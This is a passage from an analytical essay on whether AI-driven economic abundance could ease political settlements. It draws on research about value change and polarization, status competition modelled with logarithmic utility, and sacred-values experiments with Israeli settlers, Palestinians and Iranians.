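Some of the change should make a pluralist settlement easier. Most of the questions on which countries moved furthest apart are about whether other people's conduct is justifiable. A Canadian who stops minding whom his neighbour sleeps with no longer has one of the preferences that cause trouble in Sen's example of Prude and Lewd. If getting rich had this effect everywhere, abundance would eventually remove many of the objections that material compensation cannot settle. But in much of the world it has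 had this effect slowly or not at all. Countries that disagree about what their citizens may do would still have to agree on what a right to leave protects.

### Quarrels inside rich countries

In *Trump, Brexit, and the Rise of Populism* (2016), Inglehart and Norris argued that liberal values had spread far enough to cause a backlash among people with more traditional values. They placed 268 parties in 31 European countries on an ideological map, then used survey data from 2002 to 2014 to compare how well economic insecurity and cultural values predicted voting for populist parties. They found consistent support for the cultural explanation. Their book *Cultural Backlash* (2019) developed this argument into a general theory of support for authoritarian populists in Europe and the United States.

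If the theory is correct, growth produced the conflict, because the security that made young people liberal also made their grandparents feel like strangers in their own country. But Schäfer (2022) re-examined the theory in *Cultural Backlash?* and found little evidence for it. *The Cultural Origins of Populism* (2025), which compared several cultural explanations, found that a values divide between generations helps explain populism only in specific cases. This evidence does not justify assuming that every increase in tolerance causes an equal reaction against it.

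Data on hostility between parties cover a longer period. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) uses 149 surveys from 12 rich countries, going back about four decades, to measure how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards others on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States the difference was 27 points in 1978 and 56 in 2020, and it rose by an average of 5.6 points a decade.

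Among the other countries, hostility rose in five, by between 1.4 points a decade in New Zealand and 5.1 in Switzerland, and fell in six, by between 0.3 points in Japan and 3.7 in Germany. All of them grew richer over the period, so wealth did not reliably soften conflict or make it worse. The estimates for Switzerland and Japan are very uncertain because each country had only six surveys.

After 2000, hostility tended to rise everywhere except Britain and Germany. Growth in most rich countries was slower by then, which fits Friedman's theory, but many other things changed in those years too. Boxell and colleagues found that hostility rose most in countries where party elites had moved further apart and where the non-white share of the population had grown. It did not rise more where inequality rose more. These comparisons cover only 12 countries, so none of them can establish a cause.

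People can also come to dislike the other party without changing their own values. Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) used surveys from 1980 to 2020 to group people by how similar their values were. They found that Americans as a whole were no more polarised in their values than before, and that the same issues had divided them for forty years, but that the difference in values between the parties had grown. For example, a churchgoing trade unionist who once shared a party with atheists now votes with other churchgoers. But election surveys show Americans' opinions on political issues moving further apart between 2008 and 2020, so voters sorting themselves into parties by their values is probably only part of the explanation.

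Sorting makes a settlement harder because it combines disputes that people could otherwise settle separately. When each party contains both believers and atheists, a deal on taxes can pass without anyone raising abortion. Once the parties differ on abortion as well as taxes, each side has a reason to hold up the tax deal to win on abortion, and greater wealth doesn't give it a reason to stop.

### Being rich enough to vote on principle

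Economic growth may be one cause of this sorting. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, argue that voters give more weight to their values, relative to their material interests, as their incomes rise. A poor man who opposes abortion may still vote for the party that will raise his benefits. If he becomes rich enough not to need the benefits, he is more likely to vote based on his view of abortion.

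In a 2023 draft, Enke and colleagues describe asking 1,198 American voters to divide 100 points among ten issues according to how much each would affect their vote. Five issues were economic, such as taxes and health care, and five were social, such as immigration and abortion. The average voter gave the social issues 45 points in total. Voters with household incomes of at least $150,000 gave each social issue about 13% more weight than those with incomes below $10,000. The sample came from an online platform and does not represent the whole country, but the result held after controlling for age, sex, education and religiosity.

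Their model predicts that long-run growth will move low-income conservatives towards the Republicans and high-income liberals towards the Democrats, which is largely what has happened. Rich liberals are also more than 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than poor conservatives are to vote Republican. This fits the theory, in which the rich care less about voting against their economic interests.

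If the survey's relation between income and the weight on social issues held while everyone became a thousand times richer, voters would give social issues about 58 points instead of 45. That is a noticeable shift, but economics would still get 42. The calculation also assumes that the weight depends on absolute rather than relative income. Enke and colleagues build this assumption into their model, but a comparison of rich and poor Americans at one time can't test it. If voters put more weight on issues like abortion because they are richer than their neighbours, making everyone richer won't increase that weight.

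When people put more weight on values, agreement becomes harder where their principles clash, because they will compromise less on their beliefs in exchange for money. The earlier calculation about compensating Prude gave the same result for wants that level off quickly. But more weight on values does not by itself mean more conflict, since two rich neighbours may both vote on principle and have the same principles.

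### If the growth came all at once

These accounts differ about what a sudden expansion from AI would do. If Inglehart is right that security makes people tolerant, the expansion should help eventually, but mainly through children who grow up after it. The politicians and voters who have to agree on a settlement would already be adults whose values formed in a poorer world. The zero-sum study's growth results have the same limitation, because they concern growth during childhood. Chinoy and colleagues leave open whether shorter experiences later in life also change people's outlook.

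Friedman's theory predicts faster results that may not last. Suppose incomes doubled every year for ten years and then levelled off. During that decade almost everyone would live far better than before, and people should be unusually generous to one another. Afterwards they would get used to being a thousand times richer, and those who were no longer getting ahead would start comparing themselves with their neighbours again. On this view, people would have only a brief period in which to agree on common rules, and the rules would have to survive after the goodwill faded. The period of goodwill might also be when Rendall and colleagues expect governments to be most afraid of a rival's AI.

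If growth mainly moves conflict from income to identity, abundance from advanced AI would make it easier for parties to a settlement to agree on pensions and health care, but they would fight more about schools, religion and the treatment of digital minds.

This account probably describes the United States fairly well, but it doesn't fit all rich countries, because hostility between parties fell in Germany and Sweden. It is the least encouraging account for anyone who expects wealth to settle disputes about how other people live.

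All these predictions rest on correlations, and causation can run in both directions. Friedman notes that an open society makes better use of its workers and so may grow faster. A country that lets women and minorities into every job could become richer because it is tolerant.

Past growth was also slow enough for families, churches, schools and parties to adapt over a generation. A thousandfold gain in a decade would mean doubling about once a year. Friedman accepts that growth disrupts work and power, and that people have nearly always resisted such changes. Faster growth could increase both the gains that make people generous and the disruption that makes them hostile, and no country has grown fast enough to show which effect would be larger.

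How people got richer may also matter. In the expansions Friedman describes, most families got ahead by working. American men who started work in the 1970s earned about two-thirds more than their fathers' generation had when starting out, and they could see the increase as their own achievement. Someone who loses his job to an AI system and receives a much larger income from the state is also better off than his parents, but he may not feel that he has got ahead. Many of the people who told the Collective Intelligence Project they would prefer a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income would probably feel this way. Someone in this position might even conclude that the owners of AI had gained at his expense, however large his cheque was.

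## Status when everything else is cheap

Someone who gets a large cheque but still feels he has fallen behind is probably comparing himself with the people who own the machines. Making everyone richer doesn't change that comparison. The economist Fred Hirsch made this problem the centre of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), dividing the economy into a material part, which growth can expand, and a positional part, which it can't.

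Some of Hirsch's positional goods are physically scarce, such as quiet lakes, which become less quiet with every new cottage. Others are places in a ranking, such as the top job in a company. Education often works this way too. A degree can help someone get a good job because most applicants don't have one. Once everybody has one, employers ask for a second, and people study longer to compete for the same jobs. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

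Advanced AI might help with the lakes, since a society a thousand times richer could dig new ones, but it can't give two people the same top job. Hirsch also thought growth would intensify the competition, because people who spend less of their income on food and furniture have more left to bid for things growth can't make more of. Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, give the example of Van Gogh's paintings. When everyone gets richer, the number of Van Goghs stays the same, and the same people can still outbid the rest.

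### Poorer but ahead

The economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health 12 questions to find out how much income people would give up for rank. In one, respondents chose between a world where they earned twice as much as other people and a world where their own income was double that, but everyone else earned more than they did. Harvard Magazine reported that 48% chose the lower income and higher rank.

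Alpizar and colleagues note in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* that respondents cared most about their relative standing in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about it in holiday time. In a 2005 survey by the same two economists, summarised in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, health and safety were among the things for which relative standing mattered least. This supports the abundance argument, because a cure for cancer is worth nearly as much to most people if their neighbours get it too.

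However, people answering a hypothetical question don't have to give up any income, and respondents from Harvard's public health school don't represent everyone. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the surveys are wrong and that people's actual choices show them pursuing real income. But *Income and Happiness in the United States* compared people with others of their own age and found that both absolute and relative income affected happiness, with relative income mattering more. So people probably do care a good deal about rank, but the evidence doesn't settle how much income they would give up for it.

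### Adding rank to the model

A small change to Drexler's model makes room for rank. Let each person's utility be

utility = ln(own resources) + b × ln(own resources ÷ the other person's resources)

The first term is Drexler's logarithmic utility, which measures comfort. The second measures rank, and b is the weight a person gives to rank.

If everyone's resources grow a thousandfold, comfort rises by ln 1,000, or 6.91, but rank doesn't change because it depends on the ratio between people's resources. If a cleaner has £20,000 and a surgeon has £200,000, the cleaner's rank term is b ln(20,000/200,000), or −2.30b. It is the same when she has £20 million and the surgeon has £200 million.

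The survey is some evidence of the size of b. In one version, people chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Choosing the larger income adds ln 2 for comfort but subtracts 2b × ln 2, because the ratio falls from 2 to a half. Anyone with a b above 0.5 should therefore turn down the larger income, and 33% of people turned it down.

When Solnick and Hemenway also asked the question with every figure four times larger, 48% turned down the larger income. The model can't explain this, because multiplying every figure by four changes neither side of the comparison. Perhaps comfort levels off faster than a logarithm, so people who imagine themselves rich lose less comfort by choosing rank. If so, people would put still more weight on rank after a thousandfold expansion.

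Caring about rank also changes the earlier calculations about sharing and grabbing. In the table, A and B start equal and the total grows a thousandfold.

| Weight on rank (b) | How much richer A must get to be no worse off if B gets 1,000 times richer | Break-even probability of a grab for 90%, failure forfeits the expansion | Break-even probability, loser keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No richer | 92% | 73% |
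| 0.5 | 10 times | 80% | 62% |
| 1 | 32 times | 71% | 58% |
| 2 | 100 times | 58% | 55% |

Even when both parties care about rank as much as comfort (b = 1), each comes out ahead if it gets more than about 2.2% of the enlarged total. After an expansion of only 50%, each would need more than 43%. Abundance therefore makes it far easier to find a division that leaves both better off than they are now.

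Parties that care about rank as well as comfort have more reason to fight over how the total is divided. Going from half the total to 90% adds 0.59 for comfort and another 2.20b for rank, where b is the weight a party puts on rank. If a failed grab forfeits the expansion, a party with a 75% chance of success should share when it cares only about comfort and grab when b is 1.

The model assumes that people compare themselves by ratios, which makes growth look better. For someone who minds the difference in pounds, the surgeon's lead would grow from £180,000 to £180 million.

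### The machine that makes anything

The economist Alfano and the political philosopher Maffettone imagine an "all you can want machine" that produces any good at no cost. At first only some people have one. Later everyone does, and the price of every ordinary good falls to zero.

Alfano and Maffettone argue that people would still compete for status, but with different things. Wearing €870 Prada trainers shows that a person can afford them. It would no longer show this if anyone could get an identical pair by asking a machine. Human time would still be scarce, because each person has only 24 hours a day, so they expect people who want to stand out to seek goods and services that take up other people's hours. They think this already happens with handmade furniture, and point out that a British shirtmaker will embroider initials on machine-made shirts to make them look handmade.

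On one optimistic view, people would go on working for one another even if ordinary goods were free, probably with money and wages. If I want your time, I have to offer you something you can't get from your machine, which will often be my time. People could also turn down bad jobs, since nobody would need wages to eat.

The conclusion is worse for people who object to their rank. Alfano and Maffettone accept that some people's time would be worth more than others', so a singer with millions of admirers could exchange one hour of her work for many hours of other people's. Any hours one person obtained would also be unavailable to everyone else.

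They also concede that the argument fails if the machine can copy people. Digital minds of the kind Shulman and Bostrom describe could make even time plentiful. Status-seekers might then insist on biological humans, or seek something else that was still scarce.

### Bidding for what others can't have

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas similarly expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, hospitality and craft, because a human being is part of what the customer pays for. One of his reasons is that people value things more when others want them and can't have them, and that this kind of desire is hard to satisfy.

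*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports the experiments behind this claim. One involved 118 people in a university lab and a T-shirt designed for the experiment. In some sessions everyone could bid for the shirt, while in others the experimenter barred one to three people at random. The bidders weren't competing, since anyone who bid at least a randomly drawn price got a shirt. Yet the median bid was $2.50 when nobody was barred and $5 when some people were.

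The two economists repeated the test online with 100 people and a print of a painting. Each person said how much they would pay if everybody could buy the print, and how much if a random 40% could not. The median offer rose from $4 in the first case to $6 in the second. Imas's essay says it "nearly doubles", which overstates the increase. When others faced exclusion, 53% of participants offered more, 25% the same and 22% less.

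Another experiment, with 446 people, suggests why. Each bidder had three potential rivals, and coin flips would decide whether some of them could buy. Bidders who knew the others wanted the print at least as much as they did offered $3.67 on average when one rival might be shut out and 68 cents more when all three might be. Bidders who knew the others wanted it no more than they did offered about the same in both cases. So bidders seem to have been paying for other people's disappointment, and not just for rarity.

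The sums are tiny, and choices about a T-shirt are very different from choices about a constitution. But the result still poses a problem for the abundance argument. For roughly half of these people, giving everyone a good takes away part of what made it worth having, so more of the good can't compensate them. Some sellers will also have a reason to keep things scarce. Imas and Madarász mention luxury brands that destroy undamaged stock to stay exclusive, and a seller in a world of free goods could profit by rationing something that costs nothing to make.

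Human-made goods may be especially suited to conferring status. Imas describes newer work with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to that of AI-made work, apparently because bidders assumed that an AI could always make another. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people rated the same paintings or music lower when they thought a machine had made them. This preference may depend on comparison. In experiments that Columbia Business School describes, participants valued AI-labelled art up to 62% less than human-made art, but gave the human-made label extra credit only when they saw the two kinds side by side.

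The economist Philip Trammell doubts that status contests will stay focused on human labour. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he lists other things that will remain scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. He notes that some rich people already compete by owning sports teams or rocket companies, and that the purest form of this is competing to top the list of the wealthiest. He expects people who compete this way to own a growing share of all wealth, because they invest what others spend.

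A desire to own more than one's rivals would weaken Drexler's argument more than a taste for handmade shirts would. His model assumes that people gain little from a second fortune once they have a first. But someone who wants to own more than a rival, whether in factories or eventually in galaxies, would value the second fortune as much as the first.

### Starships for the rich, spacecraft for the poor

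Drexler argues that the rich can keep their lead while everyone lives well. In his 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires who stay on top and build starships, while the global poor stay at the bottom and "only have orbital spacecraft". He said he was serious. In his 2024 essay, he wrote more cautiously that a vast increase in resources can reduce the problem of relative status "to some degree", because very unequal wealth becomes compatible with a high standard of living for all.

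Proportional growth works as a reply to people who fear losing what they have. In the model, it gives everyone 6.91 more utility however much they care about status (b), so even the most status-conscious billionaire and the most resentful pauper prefer it to the present. The powerful can also accept this deal without stepping down.

People at the bottom can still ask why they should accept this deal. Suppose again that A starts with 0.9 units and B with 0.1, and that both have a b of 1. Proportional growth gives each a gain of 6.91, while an equal split gives A a gain of 4.12 and B a gain of 10.71. Both parties gain under either plan, but A prefers proportional growth by 2.79 and B prefers equality by 3.81. Those differences would be the same if the total had grown a millionfold. Drexler's version keeps the present ranking, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that ranking is unjust.

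Some objections to low rank would lose their force, though. Alfano and Maffettone note that people often care about status for practical reasons. Parents try to outspend their neighbours on a house to get their children into a better school, and high-status people get treated better. If every school were excellent, parents would have less reason to outbid each other. Drexler thinks people object to others' wealth mainly because the wealthy tend to use it at their expense. Where he is right, better schools and reliable protection from the rich could remove much of the complaint without changing anyone's rank.

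The hardest case for him is the desire for power over other people, which he says "remains problematic". In the talk he said that reducing oppression while keeping everyone's relative status is a more challenging task than ending poverty. For example, a landlord who enjoys having power over his tenants loses that pleasure as soon as they can afford to leave, so the growth that frees them makes him worse off by his own standards.

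Most people may not want this kind of power very much. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a typical person would much rather be certain of controlling his own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Guaranteeing people control over their own lives should therefore be popular. It wouldn't satisfy people who want to rule others, and they are presumably over-represented among current rulers.

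### Richer and further down

Drexler's reply also assumes that the ranking stays the same. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligent AI makes two kinds of upheaval more likely to reach an extreme, although they don't say that either is likely. One is concentration, in which wealth and influence become more unequal. At the extreme, one person or organisation owns everything. The other is permutation, in which people's current rank becomes a poor predictor of their future rank.

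They see several ways this could happen besides income shifting from workers to owners. Whoever builds the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive lead. Automated surveillance could let a regime take more for its members, since it would no longer need wide support. Rapid change could also ruin people with valuable skills while enriching those who made the right bets. Diversifying investments wouldn't fully protect anyone, because many of the best assets would be in private companies and might soar in value before outsiders could buy in.

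Concern for rank most weakens the claim that everyone gains when people swap ranks. Suppose total income grows a thousandfold but a cleaner and a surgeon change places. The surgeon's income rises from £200,000 to £20 million, which raises her comfort by 4.61, the natural log of 100. But she goes from earning ten times as much as the cleaner to earning a tenth as much, which lowers her welfare by 4.61b, where b is the weight she puts on relative income. If b is 1, she is exactly as well off as before, despite being a hundred times richer. If b is higher, she would prefer her original position.

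The cleaner welcomes the gain in status. But Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality, and having a few of the poor swap places with the rich doesn't achieve that. They recommend continuity for anyone who dislikes such shifts or expects to lose from them, which suits the surgeon better than the cleaner.

Social ranks might also become fixed after the upheaval. Bostrom and colleagues note that capital may be easier to pass on than talent, and that life extension could let its owners keep it for a very long time. Someone who was unlucky during a few turbulent years might then have a higher standard of living than any king in history but stay near the bottom for centuries.

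### More than one ladder

The model so far has assumed a single status hierarchy that includes everyone. *Polycentric status contests* (2026), an economics paper that begins from Hirsch's worry, argues that markets tend to split the worst status contests into competing hierarchies, make some positional goods disappear, and turn the most damaging contests into more useful competition for prestige. Governments, by contrast, often prop up a single hierarchy. For example, a country that allocates all its best careers by one national exam makes every child compete in the same contest.

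The IEA's *Conspicuous consumption in the twenty-first century* points out that professors and artists often have high status without high pay. People also seem to choose whom to compete with. Ghiglino and Langtry's *Status Substitution and Conspicuous Consumption* tries to explain why people buy more visible goods when their neighbours get richer, but fewer when people of their own race across a wider area get richer.

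Having many status ladders lets both sides of a comparison come out ahead, which growth can't do. Suppose A plays chess twice as well as B, and B sings twice as well as A. If both care equally about chess and singing, their rank terms are zero. If A cares only about chess and B only about singing, each has a rank term of +0.69b. Both are better off without being any richer, purely because they value different things. Here, disagreement about what makes a good life helps people get along.

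Abundance would help indirectly, by giving people the time and money to take up chess or singing. This seems more promising than any effect of growth on a single status hierarchy.

Separate status ladders wouldn't work for everyone. Attractiveness and intelligence were among the qualities in which Solnick and Hemenway's respondents most wanted to be ahead, and people can't easily opt out of those contests because others keep judging them. Separate ladders may also have a drawback. In a model that the economist Dennis Snower helped to develop, people respond to technological advance by narrowing their social groups and spending more effort on status. Once status goods make up a large enough share of production in the model, further advance makes people worse off.

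The exclusivity experiments suggest another limit. Bidders paid more to exclude others only when those others might want the print more than they did. If everyone is at the top of a status hierarchy that nobody else cares about, nobody is envied. People who want to be envied need others to compete for the same status and lose, so they would have a reason to resist splitting into separate hierarchies.

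Political power doesn't split easily either. A singer can ignore a yacht race, but she must still live under any laws the yacht owners persuade the government to pass. Having many status ladders could therefore make low rank in wealth much easier to bear, provided wealth doesn't also buy control of the rules everyone shares.

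## Sacred values: the Israeli and Palestinian peace-deal experiments

About half of the Harvard respondents were willing to give up rank for a higher income. People who hold a sacred value say they wouldn't give it up for any amount of money. If they mean it, even a thousandfold expansion won't get them to agree, and offering them a share of it might make them less willing.

Psychologists call exchanging something sacred for money a taboo trade-off. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reported that people responded to such trade-offs with moral outrage and tried to cleanse themselves morally. But most early experiments gave imaginary dilemmas to North American students, who lose nothing by refusing to name a price. The best-known later experiments tested people living through a war over things they held sacred.

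### Three versions of each deal

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Many of the settlers would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state. The refugees claimed a right to return to former homes and lands inside Israel. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

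All the participants opposed the compromises, but the researchers classed them as "moral absolutists" only if they rejected a compromise no matter how much it would benefit their own people. Among the settlers, 46% said that Jews must never give up any part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return, and more than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

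Each group took part in two experiments. In each, a random third of the participants read a peace deal that required a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added. The rest read the deal without the benefit, but with the other side giving up something it held sacred. Ginges and colleagues tried to word this concession so that it had no material value.

| Who answered | The compromise | Material benefit | Other side's symbolic concession |
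|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians renounce the right of return |
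| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, but admit no refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate, symbolically |

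### Angrier with the money than without it

Adding a material benefit to the deal made people who weren't absolutists less angry and less inclined to support violence against it, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more inclined to support violence. This contrast appeared in every experiment with students and settlers, and the absolutists among the refugees reacted like the other absolutists.

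The two offers of peace and prosperity matter most for the abundance argument, which relies on a similar offer of safety and wealth to peoples who accept a common settlement. To an absolutist, that offer can sound like a bribe. These experiments suggest that a payment can make some people angrier. The earlier calculations about compensating Prude for what Lewd reads left out this possibility and allowed only that a payment might be too small to satisfy him.

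Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust at the deal (odds ratio 0.518) and that refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack (0.519). They cut the odds that settlers would intensely support violence to a quarter of what they were (0.25). The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so better prospects of peace probably don't explain the effect.

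A concession that is symbolic for the side that receives it may be a great sacrifice for the side that makes it. Israeli recognition of the right of return calmed the refugees in the second experiment with them, but it was also the compromise that settlers had to consider in their own experiment. Each side would be giving up something sacred, which is closer to a moral trade than to a purchase and doesn't require either side to be rich.

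The study has several weaknesses. All the deals were hypothetical. It used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so halve the reported probability (the p-value) of getting such a result by chance. The main result would still be statistically significant if its p-value were doubled. But the average fall in settlers' support for violence after a symbolic concession had a one-tailed p-value of about 0.06, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05 even before doubling. Support for violence among settlers and refugees was also measured by asking them to predict how their own group would react, and those predictions could be wrong.

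The sums offered were far smaller than those AI optimists imagine. Israel had about seven million people at the time, so $1 billion a year came to roughly $140 per person. Bostrom and colleagues imagine $40,000 a year for everyone alive. Perhaps the settlers were insulted because the offer was so low, and a much larger one would have tempted them.

There is some evidence against this. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) describe asking relatives and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should get. The respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. A small sum could replace lost wages or a demolished house, but a large one would suggest that the bomber had died for money. However, this question was about rewarding an act people admired, not about paying them to give something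 up. The peace-and-prosperity offers are better evidence, because they named no sum that anyone could find too small.

### Forty billion dollars for a nuclear programme

Later studies tested whether the same thing happens in disputes with a shorter history. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) asked 75 Iranians about a deal in which Iran would give up its nuclear programme and the United States would drastically cut military aid to Israel. Half of them read a version in which the European Union would also pay Iran $40 billion. Among participants who held the programme sacred, those who read the version with the money predicted that Iranians would be angrier about the deal than those who read the other version did. The difference was large, but only eight people held the programme sacred, split between the two versions, which is too few to rely on.

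Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) later ran a much bigger survey for *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. They recruited 1,997 Iranians online, 1,418 for an experiment about nuclear energy and 579 for one about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both surrender their facilities to the United Nations. Other versions added either $40 billion for Iran or the threat of further sanctions if it refused.

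About 14% of those asked about energy said Iran should not stop the programme no matter how great the benefits. Adding money or sanctions made this group approve of the deal less and expect more anger. The two additions had about the same effect, so the researchers combined them. Suspicion that the deal was a trick didn't explain the result.

If threats backfire as bribes do, that is a problem for Drexler's case, because in the break-even calculations abundance discouraged fighting mainly by making people afraid of losing it. A believer who gets angrier when threatened with sanctions may also get angrier when warned that his stubbornness will deprive everyone of a thousandfold gain.

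In the weapons experiment, 13% said no benefit could justify stopping, but neither money nor sanctions clearly affected them. This is the clearest failure to reproduce the 2007 result. It could mean that some people say "no matter how great the benefits" without holding the value as sacred in the full sense. Dehghani and colleagues point out that Iranians connected nuclear energy more than nuclear weapons with religion and national respect, and that many of their religious leaders had forbidden the weapons. But only 75 people held the weapons programme sacred, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. A direct comparison of the two experiments found no significant difference in the pattern of results (p = 0.067 for anger and 0.55 for approval).

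Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a similar backfire among students at Islamic schools in Indonesia, who became less willing to compromise on sharia when the deal included a material incentive. In *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran studied Palestinians who regard the central issues of the conflict as sacred, whom they call devoted actors. Devoted actors were harder to influence socially, felt closer in time to past and expected events in the conflict, and did not see opportunities to escape it as individuals. This is a problem for Nozick's framework, which depends on people's readiness to leave, because devoted actors may never consider leaving.

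Atran and Ginges co-wrote all of these studies, so replications by researchers with no stake in the theory would be valuable.

### Does everyone have a price?

Some negotiation experts think sacred values are a kind of bluff. Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, quotes Leigh Thompson's view that truly sacred values cannot exist, because by the definition of a utility function everyone "has their price". That argument assumes its conclusion. Economists can define utility so that enough money makes up for any loss, but the definition doesn't show whether a particular settler would take the money.

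The psychologist Philip Tetlock has a better argument. He accepts that taboo trade-offs outrage people, but thinks many of the values involved are only "pseudo-sacred". According to *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017), researchers have mostly found people deferring to sacred values when little was at stake. As the stakes rise, deference has to decline, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause. For instance, a government may call human life priceless but still has to decide how many crash barriers to build.

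States have often compromised over land they called sacred. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, recalls that Saudi Arabia kept Jews out on the grounds that their presence would defile sacred land, but reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers during the first Gulf War, with dog tags that read "Protestant B". Successive Israeli governments called Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel dismantled its settlements there in 2005. Sosis adds that most people who say they would die for sacred land don't act as if they mean it.

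These cases show that states can give way, but they are weaker evidence about whether the most committed believers do. Israel had to remove many of the settlers in Gaza from their homes. Atran and Axelrod describe a case in which the believers themselves were offered money. The Lakota Sioux, who are very poor, have angrily refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the US government has claimed since 1877. They say their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people.

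Even where Tetlock is right, his argument is a problem for the optimists because it depends on scarcity. People compromise on sacred values when upholding them causes more hardship than they can bear. A widow who refuses to sell her husband's grave may give in if she can't feed her children, but after a thousandfold expansion she will never be that desperate. This fits Enke and colleagues' finding that voters give more weight to their values as their incomes rise. If everyone gets rich whether or not they settle, abundance lets people hold out for longer.

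If the wealth depends on a settlement, the stakes become enormous, and Tetlock would expect more people to yield. Their leaders could also present the choice as one between two sacred values. Scientific American reports that people are more willing to sell their organs for transplants when the sale is described this way, as the only means of saving lives. A promise to cure dying children might therefore succeed where a promise of money fails. But the settlers and refugees who read about a future free of violence were offered something close to that, and the absolutists among them still reacted badly.

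### One hill, two religions

Sacred values cause particular trouble when two groups claim the same object and it can't be divided. The political scientist James Fearon treats this as a bargaining problem in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). In one example, two states want $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. But if the prize is one indivisible thing, such as a throne, no such split exists, and whoever doesn't get it would rather fight.

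Fearon thinks states can usually get around this. One can pay the other, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, or they can trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without going to war. When states use none of these methods, Fearon usually blames domestic politics. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, nobody proposed that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne alternate, because alternating would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically.

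Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war is itself an expensive lottery. In Fearon's example, a coin toss for the whole prize is worth $50 to each side, while fighting is worth only $30, so both should prefer the toss even if the prize can't be divided. But the loser of the toss has nothing and can still fight for an expected $30, so he has a reason to break his promise to accept the result.

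Abundance could help hold the loser to the result of the toss. Suppose he has an even chance of seizing the site by force, and any fight forfeits the expansion for everyone. With logarithmic utility, he gains ln g if he accepts the result, where g is the factor by which the expansion multiplies his wealth. If he fights, he can expect half of what the site is worth to him. After a 50% expansion, he should fight if he values the site more than becoming 2.25 times richer. After a thousandfold expansion, he should fight only if he values it more than becoming a million times richer. This gives anyone willing to put a number on the site's value a powerful reason to keep the peace.

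An absolutist won't put a price on a sacred value. Archis' *In Statu Quo* quotes the political scientist Ron Hassner, who gives three features of holy places: nobody can subdivide them, their boundaries are clear and inflexible, and no other place, material or spiritual, can substitute for them. Dumper's *Managing Contested Holy Sites* similarly contrasts them with mineral deposits and farmland, which people can exchange, divide or pay compensation for.

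These features rule out most of Fearon's solutions. Accepting money for a sacred site is a taboo trade-off. Sharing the site or taking turns fails if the other side's presence defiles it, and Breger (2021) notes that some religious people feel sacred ground loses its sacredness if the others even set foot on it. Advanced AI might be able to build a perfect replica of the Temple Mount, but the replica would not be the site that believers say God chose.

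Believers can accept a lottery when they agree about which God decides the result, as the tribes of Israel did in the Bible when Joshua divided the promised land among them by casting lots. Two religions that disagree about that would have to treat the draw as mere chance, and a believer may think it blasphemous to let chance decide who gets God's house. If he loses, he will probably also think he still has a duty to recover the site.

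Some holy places have sharing arrangements. Fixed rules known as the Status Quo have long governed Christian holy places in Jerusalem, including which church may use which part of a building. When Israel captured the Old City in 1967, it left Muslim authorities to run the mosque compound. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) counts the arrangements made in Jerusalem that year among the successful compromises, but he is pessimistic about copying them. A summary of his work on his page *holy places* says coexistence is possible only at small folk sites, where "it matters the least".

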